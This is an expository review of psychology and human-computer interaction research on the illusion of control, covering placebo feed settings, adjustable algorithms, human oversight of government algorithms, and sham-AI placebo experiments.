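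Physical involvement can also create a feeling of control that has little to do with the odds people state. Clark and Wohl describe slot machines with a button that stops the reels. The machine has already determined the result when the player presses the button, yet many gamblers feel they caused a win. They might still give the correct odds if asked. *Click‘n’Roll* (Filippin and Crosetto, 2016) cites an experiment in which fewer than 5% of participants thought having control would raise their chance of winning, even among those who had opted to have it.

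### When errors can only go upwards

The people in all of these studies have no control. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) point out in *Keeping the illusion of control under control* that such studies can't show people underrating their control. On a scale from 0 to 100, anyone who misjudges a true value of 0 has to overrate it.

Suppose that people rate their control from 0 to 100, and that a third judge it correctly, a third would put it 20 points too low and a third 20 points too high. If their true control is 50, they answer 50, 30 and 70, which average 50. If it is 0, those who would go too low can't answer −20, so they answer 0, and the average of 0, 0 and 20 is about 7. If it is 100, no one can answer 120, and the average is about 93. The group seems to overrate its control at the low end of the scale and underrate it at the high end, although its underlying errors are the same throughout.

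Gino and colleagues therefore also studied people who did have control. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016) describes a task in which participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen, and clicking worked 0%, 15%, 85% or 100% of the time. Participants overrated their control at 0% and 15%, underrated it at 85%, and were accurate at 100%. The Gino, Sharek and Moore paper reports that participants underestimated high control across three studies.

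### Shrinkage towards a prior guess

The end of the scale can't be the only reason for these errors, because there is room to answer too low at 15% and too high at 85%. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, base a more general theory on the fact that people often have imperfect information. If someone isn't sure what they have seen, it is sensible for them to rely partly on what they expected beforehand. Their estimate is then a weighted average:

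judged control = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior guess

Here w is the weight on the evidence. Suppose w is 0.6, everyone's prior guess is 50 and the evidence is right on average. A person with no control then judges their control to be 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average, and a person with 85% control judges theirs to be 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 71.

| True control | Judged control | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
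| 0 | 20 | +20 |
| 15 | 29 | +14 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 85 | 71 | −14 |
| 100, if still unsure | 80 | −20 |
| 100, if certain | 100 | 0 |

The signed error is always 0.4 × (50 − true control), so estimates shrink towards the prior guess of 50. People therefore overrate control when it is below 50 and underrate it when it is above 50. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* applies the same logic to people's judgments of their own performance, which tend to be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

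The weight, w, depends on how reliable the evidence is. In the standard statistical version of the formula, w is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the evidence. If the prior has a variance of 900 (a standard deviation of 30 points) and the noise has a variance of 600, w is 900/1,500, or 0.6. If there is no noise, w is 1 and the prior guess has no effect.

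This is why the error disappears at 100% control. If every click changes the screen, and the screen never changes without a click, people soon have little reason to doubt that they have full control, because a single failed click would show that they didn't. At 85%, a few dozen clicks are also compatible with 75% or 90%, so their prior guess still affects their estimate. Zero control can be just as hard to recognize when the outcome also happens by itself, as in the button-and-light experiments, because some presses will coincide with the light by chance.

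If people's prior guess were 80% control instead of 50%, the same weights would make them judge zero control as 32% and 85% control as 83%. They would then overrate their control in most situations. Collins argues that in daily life, where people do influence many outcomes, underrating control could be the more serious error. To find out which error is more common, researchers would have to know how much control people typically have, as well as how they judge it. Similarly, people who are asked only about tasks that an AI system fails at will tend to look as though they overrate it.

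Neither the end of the scale nor shrinkage fully explains the illusion of control. In the experiment by Msetfi and colleagues, the scale ran from −100 to 100, so people with no control could err in either direction. Shrinkage could still push their ratings above zero if they expected to have some control, but with a fixed prior and fixed weights, the push would be the same whether the outcome was rare or common. People generally give higher ratings when the outcome is common, and that difference must come from something else, such as how they count coincidences.

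Yon's participants also erred in both directions. They sometimes missed control that was real, though they more often claimed control they didn't have.

### The data behind the 2011 paper

The evidence from Gino, Sharek and Moore warrants caution. Several of Francesca Gino's other papers have faced allegations of fraudulent data, though she denies wrongdoing. After the allegations, her collaborators began documenting who handled the data in their joint papers on a website called Many Co-Authors. In an April 2024 note, Don Moore writes that Gino handled all the data files for the 2011 paper and that he never had access to the raw data for any of its three studies.

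Moore also reports that he and others ran a preregistered direct replication of Study 2, which largely reproduced the original results. This makes the claim that people underrate control considerably more credible. The other two studies still lack a comparable check. The argument about the end of the scale is arithmetic and doesn't depend on any of this data.

### Whether it could pay to overrate control

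Shrinkage makes people err in both directions, but errors in one direction may do less harm. Gossner and Steiner (2016), in *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases*, model a person who sees how likely she is to have a lot of control but can't remember the exact figure when she has to act. They show that, under certain conditions, she does best if her memory errs on the high side.

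A wrong belief about control harms a person only if it changes which option she chooses. When she has a lot of control, her options tend to differ more in value, so fewer are nearly tied and a small error is less likely to change her choice. Overestimating control therefore tends to do less harm than underestimating it by the same amount.

For instance, suppose a worker repeatedly chooses between two projects. Each project's value is its benefit multiplied by her effectiveness, minus its cost. The benefits and costs are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Her true effectiveness is 1. She picks the worse project about 6% of the time if she believes her effectiveness is 1.5, and about 10% of the time if she believes it is 0.5. Her average loss is about 2.6 times as large when she believes it is 0.5.

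The model shows that such a bias could be useful, but people may overrate control for other reasons. It also assumes that some error is unavoidable, since a person who remembered the true figure would do better than a biased one. An experiment could test for the bias by giving people about 50% control, so that they had equal room to err in both directions. If they still overrated their control, the result would fit both the model and ordinary shrinkage towards a prior guess above 50%. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would have to ask people beforehand how much control they expected to have.

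## Feeling in control of an algorithm

Social media sites offer settings like "see fewer posts like this". A user who clicks one can't see the feed she would have had without it, so she can't work out ΔP (the difference her click makes). If the next few posts happen to be better, she may credit the setting. Researchers have tested how people react to such settings by building some that don't work.

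Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The illusion of control: Placebo effects of control settings*, gave people an experimental social media feed. Viewers were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, even if the controls worked at random. This is weak evidence of perceived control, because people can enjoy a feed more without thinking they shaped it. Users also often took responsibility when the feed didn't match their expectations, even with random controls. This is better evidence, because it makes sense for people to blame their settings only if they believe the settings affected the feed.

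When people in the same study tried to control their real feeds, using the existing settings had little effect on their satisfaction, and they often resorted to workarounds such as scrolling quickly.

### Retesting the placebo slider

A team including Kristen Vaccaro has since repeated the experiment on a larger scale (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*). They had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity. Others had an identical-looking placebo slider, which divided the feed at random into seven parts and showed a different part at each position. The rest had no slider. Participants then rated how satisfied they were with the feed and, separately, how much control they felt over it.

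The team wanted to know why a placebo slider would please anyone, so they tested four explanations that make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed | People who use a slider feel more in control and are therefore more satisfied |
| Sovereignty: people like being able to take control | A slider raises both ratings even if people leave it alone |
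| Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Any button raises satisfaction, but not the feeling of control |
| Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied | A shuffled feed raises satisfaction without any slider |

To test the last two, some people without a slider got a shuffled feed, and others got a button that only swapped the first two threads.

Satisfaction hardly differed between the groups. The largest gap, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider, was about 0.13 points on a 7-point scale. These results are also compatible with no effect. In the 2018 study, a placebo slider had raised satisfaction by about 1 point.

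Most people didn't use the sliders, including all but 64 of the 226 people with the placebo slider. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using the placebo slider raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. The estimate for the working slider was similar. An unused slider, the swap button and the shuffled feed made no practical difference to satisfaction, so the researchers favour the expectations explanation.

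That conclusion is tentative, because people decided for themselves whether to use the slider. The team adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how far people generally think they control their lives, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The team also chose not to measure people's expectations, because asking about expectations can change them. The sample was drawn at random from American households, but it is less representative than that suggests, because only 14.5% completed the survey and the team then discarded hundreds of careless responses.

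Even the 12% who felt in control weren't necessarily under an illusion, because moving the placebo slider did change which posts appeared. Users were wrong only if they thought it had selected more popular or less popular posts, and their ratings of the statement "I felt in control" don't show whether they thought so.

A smaller follow-up, with 123 Twitter users who saw their own feeds, had a similar problem. People with a slider felt more in control even if they didn't use it, but only those who used it were more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that by feeling in control, non-users meant they could have changed the feed, while users meant they had changed it. If so, only the users were making a claim about ΔP.

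The 2018 effect may have been larger because the slider was more useful. That study showed participants ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider let them see more posts. In the new study, participants could see more by scrolling.

Even a setting that isn't a placebo can create an illusion of control if people overestimate what it does. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier research in which some Facebook users believed that opting out of personalised ads also stopped the company from tracking them.

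### Algorithms that people can adjust

People may also want some control over an algorithm before they agree to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average, and they earned more for accurate forecasts.

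In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they couldn't alter its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose the model, and when they could overrule half of the forecasts, 73% did. The second study, with 816 participants, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
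|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.3 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.0 points |

A 2-point adjustment makes little difference when the model is off by 17.5 points on average. Even moving every forecast 2 points in the right direction would only reduce the average error to 15.5. The bonus was 20 cents for any average error between 15 and 20 points, so this improvement would not have increased it.

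The study didn't measure perceived control, so it can't show whether participants had an illusion of control. They knew the exact limit on their adjustments and may have understood how little control they had. Perhaps they just disliked handing over the whole task. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts raised their willingness to use them by a similar amount whether the forecasts came from an algorithm (46% to 69%) or another person (21% to 41%), so the effect isn't specific to algorithms.

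In their third study, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people either to use the model's forecasts unchanged or to adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, and they were equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. They also rated the model more highly relative to themselves. When they chose a method for a second round, 30% of them picked the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to adjust the forecasts.

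This higher opinion of the model was more accurate. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 points on average, and people who used the model alone were off by 18.2. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 points were off by 17.9, which is not reliably better than the model alone, and those who adjusted them without limit were off by 20.3. People had picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Limited control therefore seems to have helped mainly by getting people to use a model that forecast better than they did.

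### Correcting a system that never learns

People might overrate a system more if they believe they are training it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this in three experiments. Their participants gave the type of feedback the researchers assigned, whereas the Twitter users could ignore the slider.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the human faces in 90 photographs, shown in three rounds. Some only marked each result right or wrong. Others also had to correct mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around the faces. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for it to "update". In fact, the researchers had prepared all the results by hand, and 80% were right in each round.

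Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference to how accurate they thought it was or how much they trusted it. One reason may be that they only half believed it. Asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, they averaged 4.71 on a 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral. They still perceived some control over a system that did not use their feedback, though the researchers had given them good reason to believe that it did.

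Correcting the mistakes gave people, if anything, a worse impression of the system. People who redrew boxes thought it had changed more for the worse than people who only marked results did. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that an error is easier to remember if you had to fix it. They also write in their summary that such corrections lowered perceived accuracy and trust, as they had in an earlier version of the study. But in the expanded experiment, which reused some of the earlier data, the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = .050) and trust did not differ reliably.

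People thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first, whatever feedback they gave. In the other two experiments, people made the opposite mistake. A program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with 80% accuracy throughout, and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions and rated the words, and some also chose better words. All three groups thought the program became more accurate. This happened with 144 online workers and again with 94 people from a university computing department. In the second of these experiments, the researchers varied the order of the passages to make sure that it wasn't the cause.

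Honeycutt and colleagues think feedback had no negative effect here because choosing relevant words is more a matter of opinion than finding a face. People may also have come to accept the program's reasoning as they grew used to it. But the tasks differed in other ways, so the experiments don't isolate the role of opinion.

The people who gave no feedback are the most useful comparison. No one had told them to expect a change, yet they saw much the same improvement in a system that had not changed. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers for a week and thinks they are getting better may well credit her ratings, but she might have seen the same improvement without giving any.

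### Predicting when an AI will fail

A person who supervises an AI system, rather than adjusting it, needs to know when to step in. *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can tell when an AI is about to fail. The 119 participants, students in Zurich, first played 30 rounds of a video game in which they had to land a spaceship between two flags. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each of 40 landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human, and guessed whether it would succeed. The researchers matched the recordings so that the AI and the human each succeeded 60% of the time.

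The students correctly predicted the outcome of about 59% of the AI's landings and 68% of the human's. They would have scored 60% on both by answering "success" every time, though they didn't know that. Failures matter most to a supervisor. When the screen showed who was flying, students predicted 54% of the AI's failures and 66% of the human's.

The gap was similar when students didn't know who was flying, so it seems to come from how the AI flew. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down. The AI, which had learned by trial and error, tended to land outside the flags and slide across the ground between them. An AI that flew more like a person might have been easier to predict.

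On average, the students thought they had guessed about 60% of the AI's landings correctly, which was close to the truth, so they didn't overrate their ability to predict it. But they also thought they had done no better with the human pilot, when in fact they had.

The better players did tend to overrate themselves. For every extra 10 percentage points of flights they landed in practice, students thought they had predicted about 2 points more of the recorded landings correctly, but their accuracy didn't rise to match. Kandul and colleagues estimate that someone who landed half of her own flights would expect to be right about 70% of the time with the AI, but would actually be right about 60% of the time. The average student landed only 10.5% of flights. If this overconfidence applies outside the game, an expert at a task could be too confident about supervising an AI that does the task differently.

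### Who gets the blame

Onlookers can also overrate how much control a supervisor has. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, studied machines such as self-driving cars that let a person take over. Participants wanted this manual mode even when the AI was more efficient and the option cost extra. When the AI made a mistake, participants blamed the human more if a manual mode existed, even if the human had no time or ability to use it.

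The researchers examined two reasons for this. A manual mode makes people more inclined to see the human as a cause of the accident and makes it easier to imagine her preventing it. If she couldn't have intervened in time, she had almost no control, so people who see her as a cause are overrating her control.

Blame alone doesn't prove that observers made this mistake, because they might accept that the driver could do nothing in the last second and still blame her for letting the car drive. *The Illusion of Control: How Manual Mode Shifts Blame from AI to Humans*, from the American Council on Science and Health, compares the finding to a legal principle that holds people responsible for harm if they willingly put themselves in the situation that led to it, as drunk drivers do. The article adds that a manual mode reduces the blame placed on the manufacturer and the AI, so a company could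 benefit from including one that hardly anyone can use in time.

### The argument against nominal oversight

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to supervise them. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this can make people more confident without making them safer. He reviewed 41 policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials could use their own judgment, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful".

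Green bases this argument on evidence that people are poor at overseeing algorithms. They accept bad advice from automated systems, a tendency called automation bias, and also overrule good advice. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial. Green adds that governments usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

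Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of the errors but also overturns 27 of the 900 correct decisions, leaving 107 errors, seven more than without her. Someone who assumes that she catches half the errors and overturns no correct decisions would expect 50 errors, and would therefore overrate the accuracy of the whole process by 5.7 percentage points. The requirement for a reviewer produced this false belief.

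Green sees this pattern in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges use a program called COMPAS when deciding sentences. COMPAS estimates how likely defendants are to be arrested again. The court knew the program had flaws but relied on judges to use their discretion. It also upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received it without the program. Green argues that if the program must not change any decisions, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change them, the court needed evidence that judges can correct its mistakes.

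Green also argues that oversight rules move the blame to the wrong people. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Like a driver with a useless manual mode, the officers took the blame for a system that others had chosen. Green acknowledges that they could have investigated more carefully, so they did have some control.

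### The case for keeping a person involved

Oversight can have aims other than accuracy. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists dignity, legitimacy and accountability. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear her case, even if that person makes as many errors as the machine. This is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it doesn't imply that the reviewer will reduce mistakes.

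Others accept much of the criticism and want better oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that people who must approve every decision start to rubber-stamp them when there are too many. It recommends requiring individual approval only when a lot of money or a vulnerable person is involved, and having people monitor the other decisions or review overall results. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and says that overseers must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness may not be enough, since Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training.

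Green accepts that oversight can improve. In some experiments, it has helped to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He doubts such measures can fix the problem entirely, and thinks governments should improve an algorithm they don't trust or stop using it.

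Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the overseer. If officials would use the same algorithm anyway, even a reviewer who catches only a few errors may be worth having, provided that she doesn't introduce more. If they would have rejected the algorithm or fixed it first, adding a reviewer could do harm by making the algorithm acceptable. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues show that a little human control can make people more willing to use an algorithm. That willingness was a benefit in the experiments because the model was better than the people, but with a worse model it would be the danger that Green describes.

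### Does oversight make people too confident?

Green's evidence of a false sense of security comes from court rulings and official statements, which show how institutions justified their algorithms but don't measure what anyone believed. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved in the decision. This added trust is excessive only if the human contributes less than people think.

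Recent experiments have focused on people who oversee AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, correct. In one, some participants first had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that it is hard to give such judges meaningful help.

*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them stop at mandatory checkpoints. After a short trial, 22 of 63 users rated their trust in its AI-written summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. The average was about 3, and the more trusting users tended to expect the system to save them more time. The checkpoints clearly didn't make everyone cautious, but it is unknown whether they made anyone more confident, because every user had them.

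## What happens when people are told that an AI is helping

Before researchers can say that people overrate a working AI, they have to measure how much it contributes to the result. They can avoid this by using a sham AI. They tell participants that an AI is helping with a task when none is, and the task is the same whatever participants are told.

Researchers then measure how well people expect to do, how well they do, and how well they later think they did. They need all three measures because a false belief that an AI is helping can itself improve performance. People who expect help may concentrate harder and solve more problems, which is a placebo effect.

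Telling people that an AI is helping when it contributes nothing is the cleanest way to test whether words alone can create a belief in an AI's capability. Researchers randomize which description people hear, or the order in which they hear them, so a reliable difference in expectations must come from the description. Any expected benefit is an error unless the belief itself brings one about. People can usually also answer that the AI will make them worse, so they can err in either direction. But it is reasonable to believe a researcher's description of her own system, so what people think after using it is more revealing than what they expect beforehand.

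Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people unscramble letters into English words, with 45 seconds per puzzle. They told one group that an AI would monitor their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. The webcam turned on and an animation imitated an analysis, but the program recorded nothing. They told a second group that puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that the puzzles would not adapt. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

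### Expectations rise before anyone has tried the system

In this first experiment, 255 of the 369 participants passed the checks for attention and effort. People told that the puzzles would respond to their mistakes had higher expectations of their own performance than the group without an AI. The effect size, r, was 0.24, where 0.1 is usually considered small and 0.5 large. The webcam story had no reliable effect (r = 0.14).

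In Kosch and colleagues' second experiment, telling people that an AI was helping had a large effect on their expectations (r = 0.64). Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, and this contrast may have made the AI's promised advantage more obvious. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. Their actual scores work out to about 24.5 and 24.3. They overestimated the AI's benefit by about three puzzles because they underestimated how well they would do alone, while their forecast with the AI was almost exactly right.

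In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower expectations instead. In a laboratory, 64 people saw a letter flash on a screen for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two letters it was. They did this 400 times with electrodes on their fingers. For half of the trials, they thought an AI was adjusting the pace to their performance and stress. Some had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and others had read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

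Both groups thought they would do better with the AI. Averaged over estimates from before and after the task, people put their score at 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. Excluding six people who did very badly or missed many trials, they got about 180 right with it and 179 without. Here too, people overrated the AI's contribution and underrated their own ability.

Kloft and colleagues conclude that AI's general reputation outweighs what a researcher says about a particular system. Their online follow-up, in which 90 people read only the negative description, suggests that inattention also contributes. People who could continue without understanding the description expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI. Those who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing expected about 3 more, which is not reliably different from zero. They still thought the AI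 would make them somewhat faster.

Kosch's team published their results before ChatGPT came out, and experience with chatbots might since have made people harder to impress. A later study by von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested a much more familiar tool, an ordinary computer mouse. AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or that its AI is more capable than it is. Some "AI" mice on sale, for example, just add a button that opens a chatbot.

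The 28 participants, all students, used the same mouse under three conditions, in varying order. In one, they heard nothing special about it. In another, they heard that a predictive AI was smoothing and speeding up the cursor, and the experimenters staged a small connection error to make this convincing. In a third, they rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly let an AI use their heart rate and sweat. Participants rated how well they expected to do in each condition compared with the others, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and 5.6 for both AI conditions.

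### Performance hardly changes

A mouse is a good test case because researchers can measure pointing precisely. Fitts' law says that the time it takes to reach a target depends on its distance, D, and its width, W:

time = a + b × log₂(2D/W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device, and the logarithm measures difficulty in bits. A target 50 pixels wide and 400 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(16), or 4 bits. Halving the width raises the difficulty to 5 bits. With the plain mouse, each extra bit added about a fifth of a second to the students' time.

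Throughput is difficulty divided by time, measured in bits per second. A person could raise it by clicking fast and carelessly, so von Felten and colleagues calculated difficulty from the spread of each person's clicks instead of the target's drawn width. An AI that really steadied the cursor should raise throughput or reduce missed clicks.

| Same mouse, three descriptions | Throughput (bits per second) | Missed clicks |
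|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.54 | 9.0% |
| Predictive AI | 5.57 | 8.2% |
| AI with body sensor | 5.60 | 9.0% |

None of these differences is reliable. With 28 people, the study could detect a medium-sized effect but would probably miss a very small one.

The word puzzles in Kosch's second experiment gave a similar result. The data were 7.7 times more likely if the sham AI had no effect on performance than if it had one. People who expected more from the AI did tend to improve more with it (r = 0.28), which Kosch and colleagues treat as partial support for a placebo effect on performance. But the description of the AI led people to expect to solve three more puzzles on average, and their scores stayed the same. If higher expectations improved performance, scores should have risen too, so something else probably explains the correlation.

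Kloft and colleagues do report that participants performed better with the sham AI. They answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and their accuracy was 90.1% instead of 89.4%. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. In the fitted model, the difference came mainly from participants gathering evidence faster.

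There are reasons to doubt this. With 58 people, an ordinary paired test on a speed difference of 0.12 standard deviations gives a t value of about 0.9, and about 2 is needed for statistical significance. The published analysis treats the effect as reliable, but it used thousands of single trials and didn't allow for the AI condition changing some people's speed more than others'. The effect also didn't depend on whether participants later said they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it, though this check is weak because only ten said they hadn't believed at all. Practice made a bigger difference, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first. Aalto University titled its press release *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, which greatly overstates a gain of seven milliseconds.

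Negative descriptions might harm performance (a nocebo effect) more than positive ones help it. Barbon (2026) found that among older adults doing a perceptual task, positive suggestions about an intervention changed only expectations, while negative suggestions were associated with worse performance. Kloft's participants showed no such decline, perhaps because the negative description didn't make them expect to do worse.

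### Taking risks with imaginary help

A belief that doesn't improve performance might still change decisions. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023), people wore a cap of electrodes and were told that an AI would read their brain activity and tune inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking, but there were no sounds. They then played a card game in which each winning card added 10 or 30 points, while a losing card subtracted 250 or 750 and ended the round. The game briefly showed all 27 cards, then shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow, so that players might think the "augmentation" helped them keep track.

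The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the augmentation and 347 without it. But on average, they did not turn over reliably more cards when they thought it was on. Only those who expected larger gains from it took more risks with it. This is consistent with people acting on their beliefs, since turning over more cards makes sense for someone who thinks she knows where the losing ones are. But the expectations were not randomly assigned, and people who expected a lot from the device may have differed from the others in ways that also affect risk-taking. The study therefore gives only tentative support to the claim in its subtitle that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking.

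### What people believe after trying it

People think less of a sham AI after using it, but their opinion of working alone often falls at least as much. In the second puzzle experiment, ratings fell by more than one point out of 7 in both conditions, so the sham AI was still rated higher (r = 0.45). In the first, people who had been told that the puzzles would respond to their mistakes could have checked whether an easier puzzle followed each error. They still agreed more than the group without an AI that the difficulty had adapted well (4.3 out of 7, against 3.5). In a random sequence, easy puzzles will follow some mistakes by chance, which can look like help, just as a light that happens to come on after a button press can look like control.

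People's answers also depend on the question. When Kloft's participants compared their scores with and without the AI, they favoured the AI even after using it. But when asked whether it had improved their performance, they gave an average answer of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is neutral.

Villa and colleagues report that people still believed in the augmentation after the card game, but their test compared the average rating, 4.4, with a "neutral" value of 3. The middle of a 7-point scale is 4, and with 27 people whose answers varied this much, 4.4 is not reliably above 4. It is not reliably below the earlier level of 4.8 either, so the study is too small to tell whether the belief lasted.

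In the mouse experiment, telling people that an AI was helping had no reliable effect on their ratings of workload or usability, although they rated the version with the sensor as less usable (73 out of 100, against 83 for the plain mouse). In interviews, most said they had noticed some AI support, and described the predictive version as "smoother" or "faster". The questionnaires didn't include a question about whether the AI had helped, so the ratings can't show that people had stopped believing it did.

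| Study | Expectations before use | Performance or behaviour | Judgments after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first experiment | Higher for one of two AI stories | No reliable change | Higher for the same story |
| Kosch and colleagues, second experiment | Higher | No reliable change | Higher |
| Kloft and colleagues | Higher, even after a negative description | Tiny, doubtful gain | Higher in comparisons, neutral in direct ratings |
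| Villa and colleagues | Higher | No reliable overall change in risk-taking | Unclear |
| von Felten and colleagues | Higher | No reliable change | No reliable change in questionnaires, but praise in interviews |

Judgments after use matter because researchers often evaluate new AI tools by asking people how they liked them. Villa, Welsch and Denisova (2024), in *Evaluating Interactive AI*, argue that such studies need placebo controls, as drug trials do. A new tool would then have to beat both the old tool and a sham version. Kosch's team searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies that compared a working system with a sham one.

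### Descriptions of an AI that works

Descriptions can also affect how people judge working AI systems. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw energy ratings, 68 chose the three-star version, which had the better energy rating. They wrote about as many prompts as those who chose the five-star version, and of similar length, but they were less satisfied (a median of 5.3 out of 7, against 6.0) and rated the quality lower. This is consistent with a placebo effect, but people chose their own version, so those who chose three stars may already have been harder to please.

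Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, randomly assigned 310 people to read one of three descriptions of a mental health chatbot before talking to it for about half an hour. The descriptions said that it cared about them, that it was manipulative or that it had no motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring agreed with that description afterwards, but fewer than half of those told it was manipulative agreed with theirs.

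About half of the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.1 out of 7 after reading that it was caring, 4.6 after reading that it had no motives and 3.8 after reading that it was manipulative. The caring description also raised ratings of its mental health advice to 4.5, compared with 3.7 for the no-motives description. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that matches patterns in what users type. They rated its trustworthiness at about 2 whichever description they had read, and mostly agreed that it often said things that made no sense. A description seems to matter less when a system's failures are obvious.

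The experiment can't show which group overrated the chatbot, because nobody measured how trustworthy it was or how good its advice was. It also differs from the sham-AI studies because a chatbot's replies depend on what people write. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-3 grew more negative over time among people who thought it was manipulative. If people write to a chatbot with suspicion and its replies become more negative as a result, the description they were given has changed its behaviour as well as their opinion of it. But this analysis grouped people by what they believed at the end, so a bad conversation may also have caused the belief.

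Labeling something as AI doesn't always make people rate it more highly. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), British adults thought an article was less accurate when it was labeled as written by AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) found that people rated relationship advice much the same whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warnings that a chatbot tends to flatter its users lowered trust by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and had little effect on how far people followed its advice. People may expect AI to speed up a task without expecting it to write more accurately than a person.

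### Are participants just being polite?

People told about a new AI system may say it will help because that seems to be the answer the researcher wants. This is a problem for sham-AI studies because the outcomes that change most reliably are the ones people can adjust to please an experimenter, while speed and accuracy hardly change. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises the same problem for studies of AI labels, because researchers can't tell from ratings given afterwards what people perceive and what they are merely willing to say.

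Kloft and colleagues reply that their participants stayed optimistic even after reading that the AI made performance worse, whereas people eager to please should have lowered their expectations. This is a fair point, but some participants may not have taken in the description, and others may have assumed that researchers who had built an AI still hoped it would work. The mouse experiment provides somewhat better evidence, because students who only wanted to be polite should also have given the AI versions better usability scores, and they didn't. Their praise in the interviews is less convincing, since they were speaking to the people who had set up the mouse.

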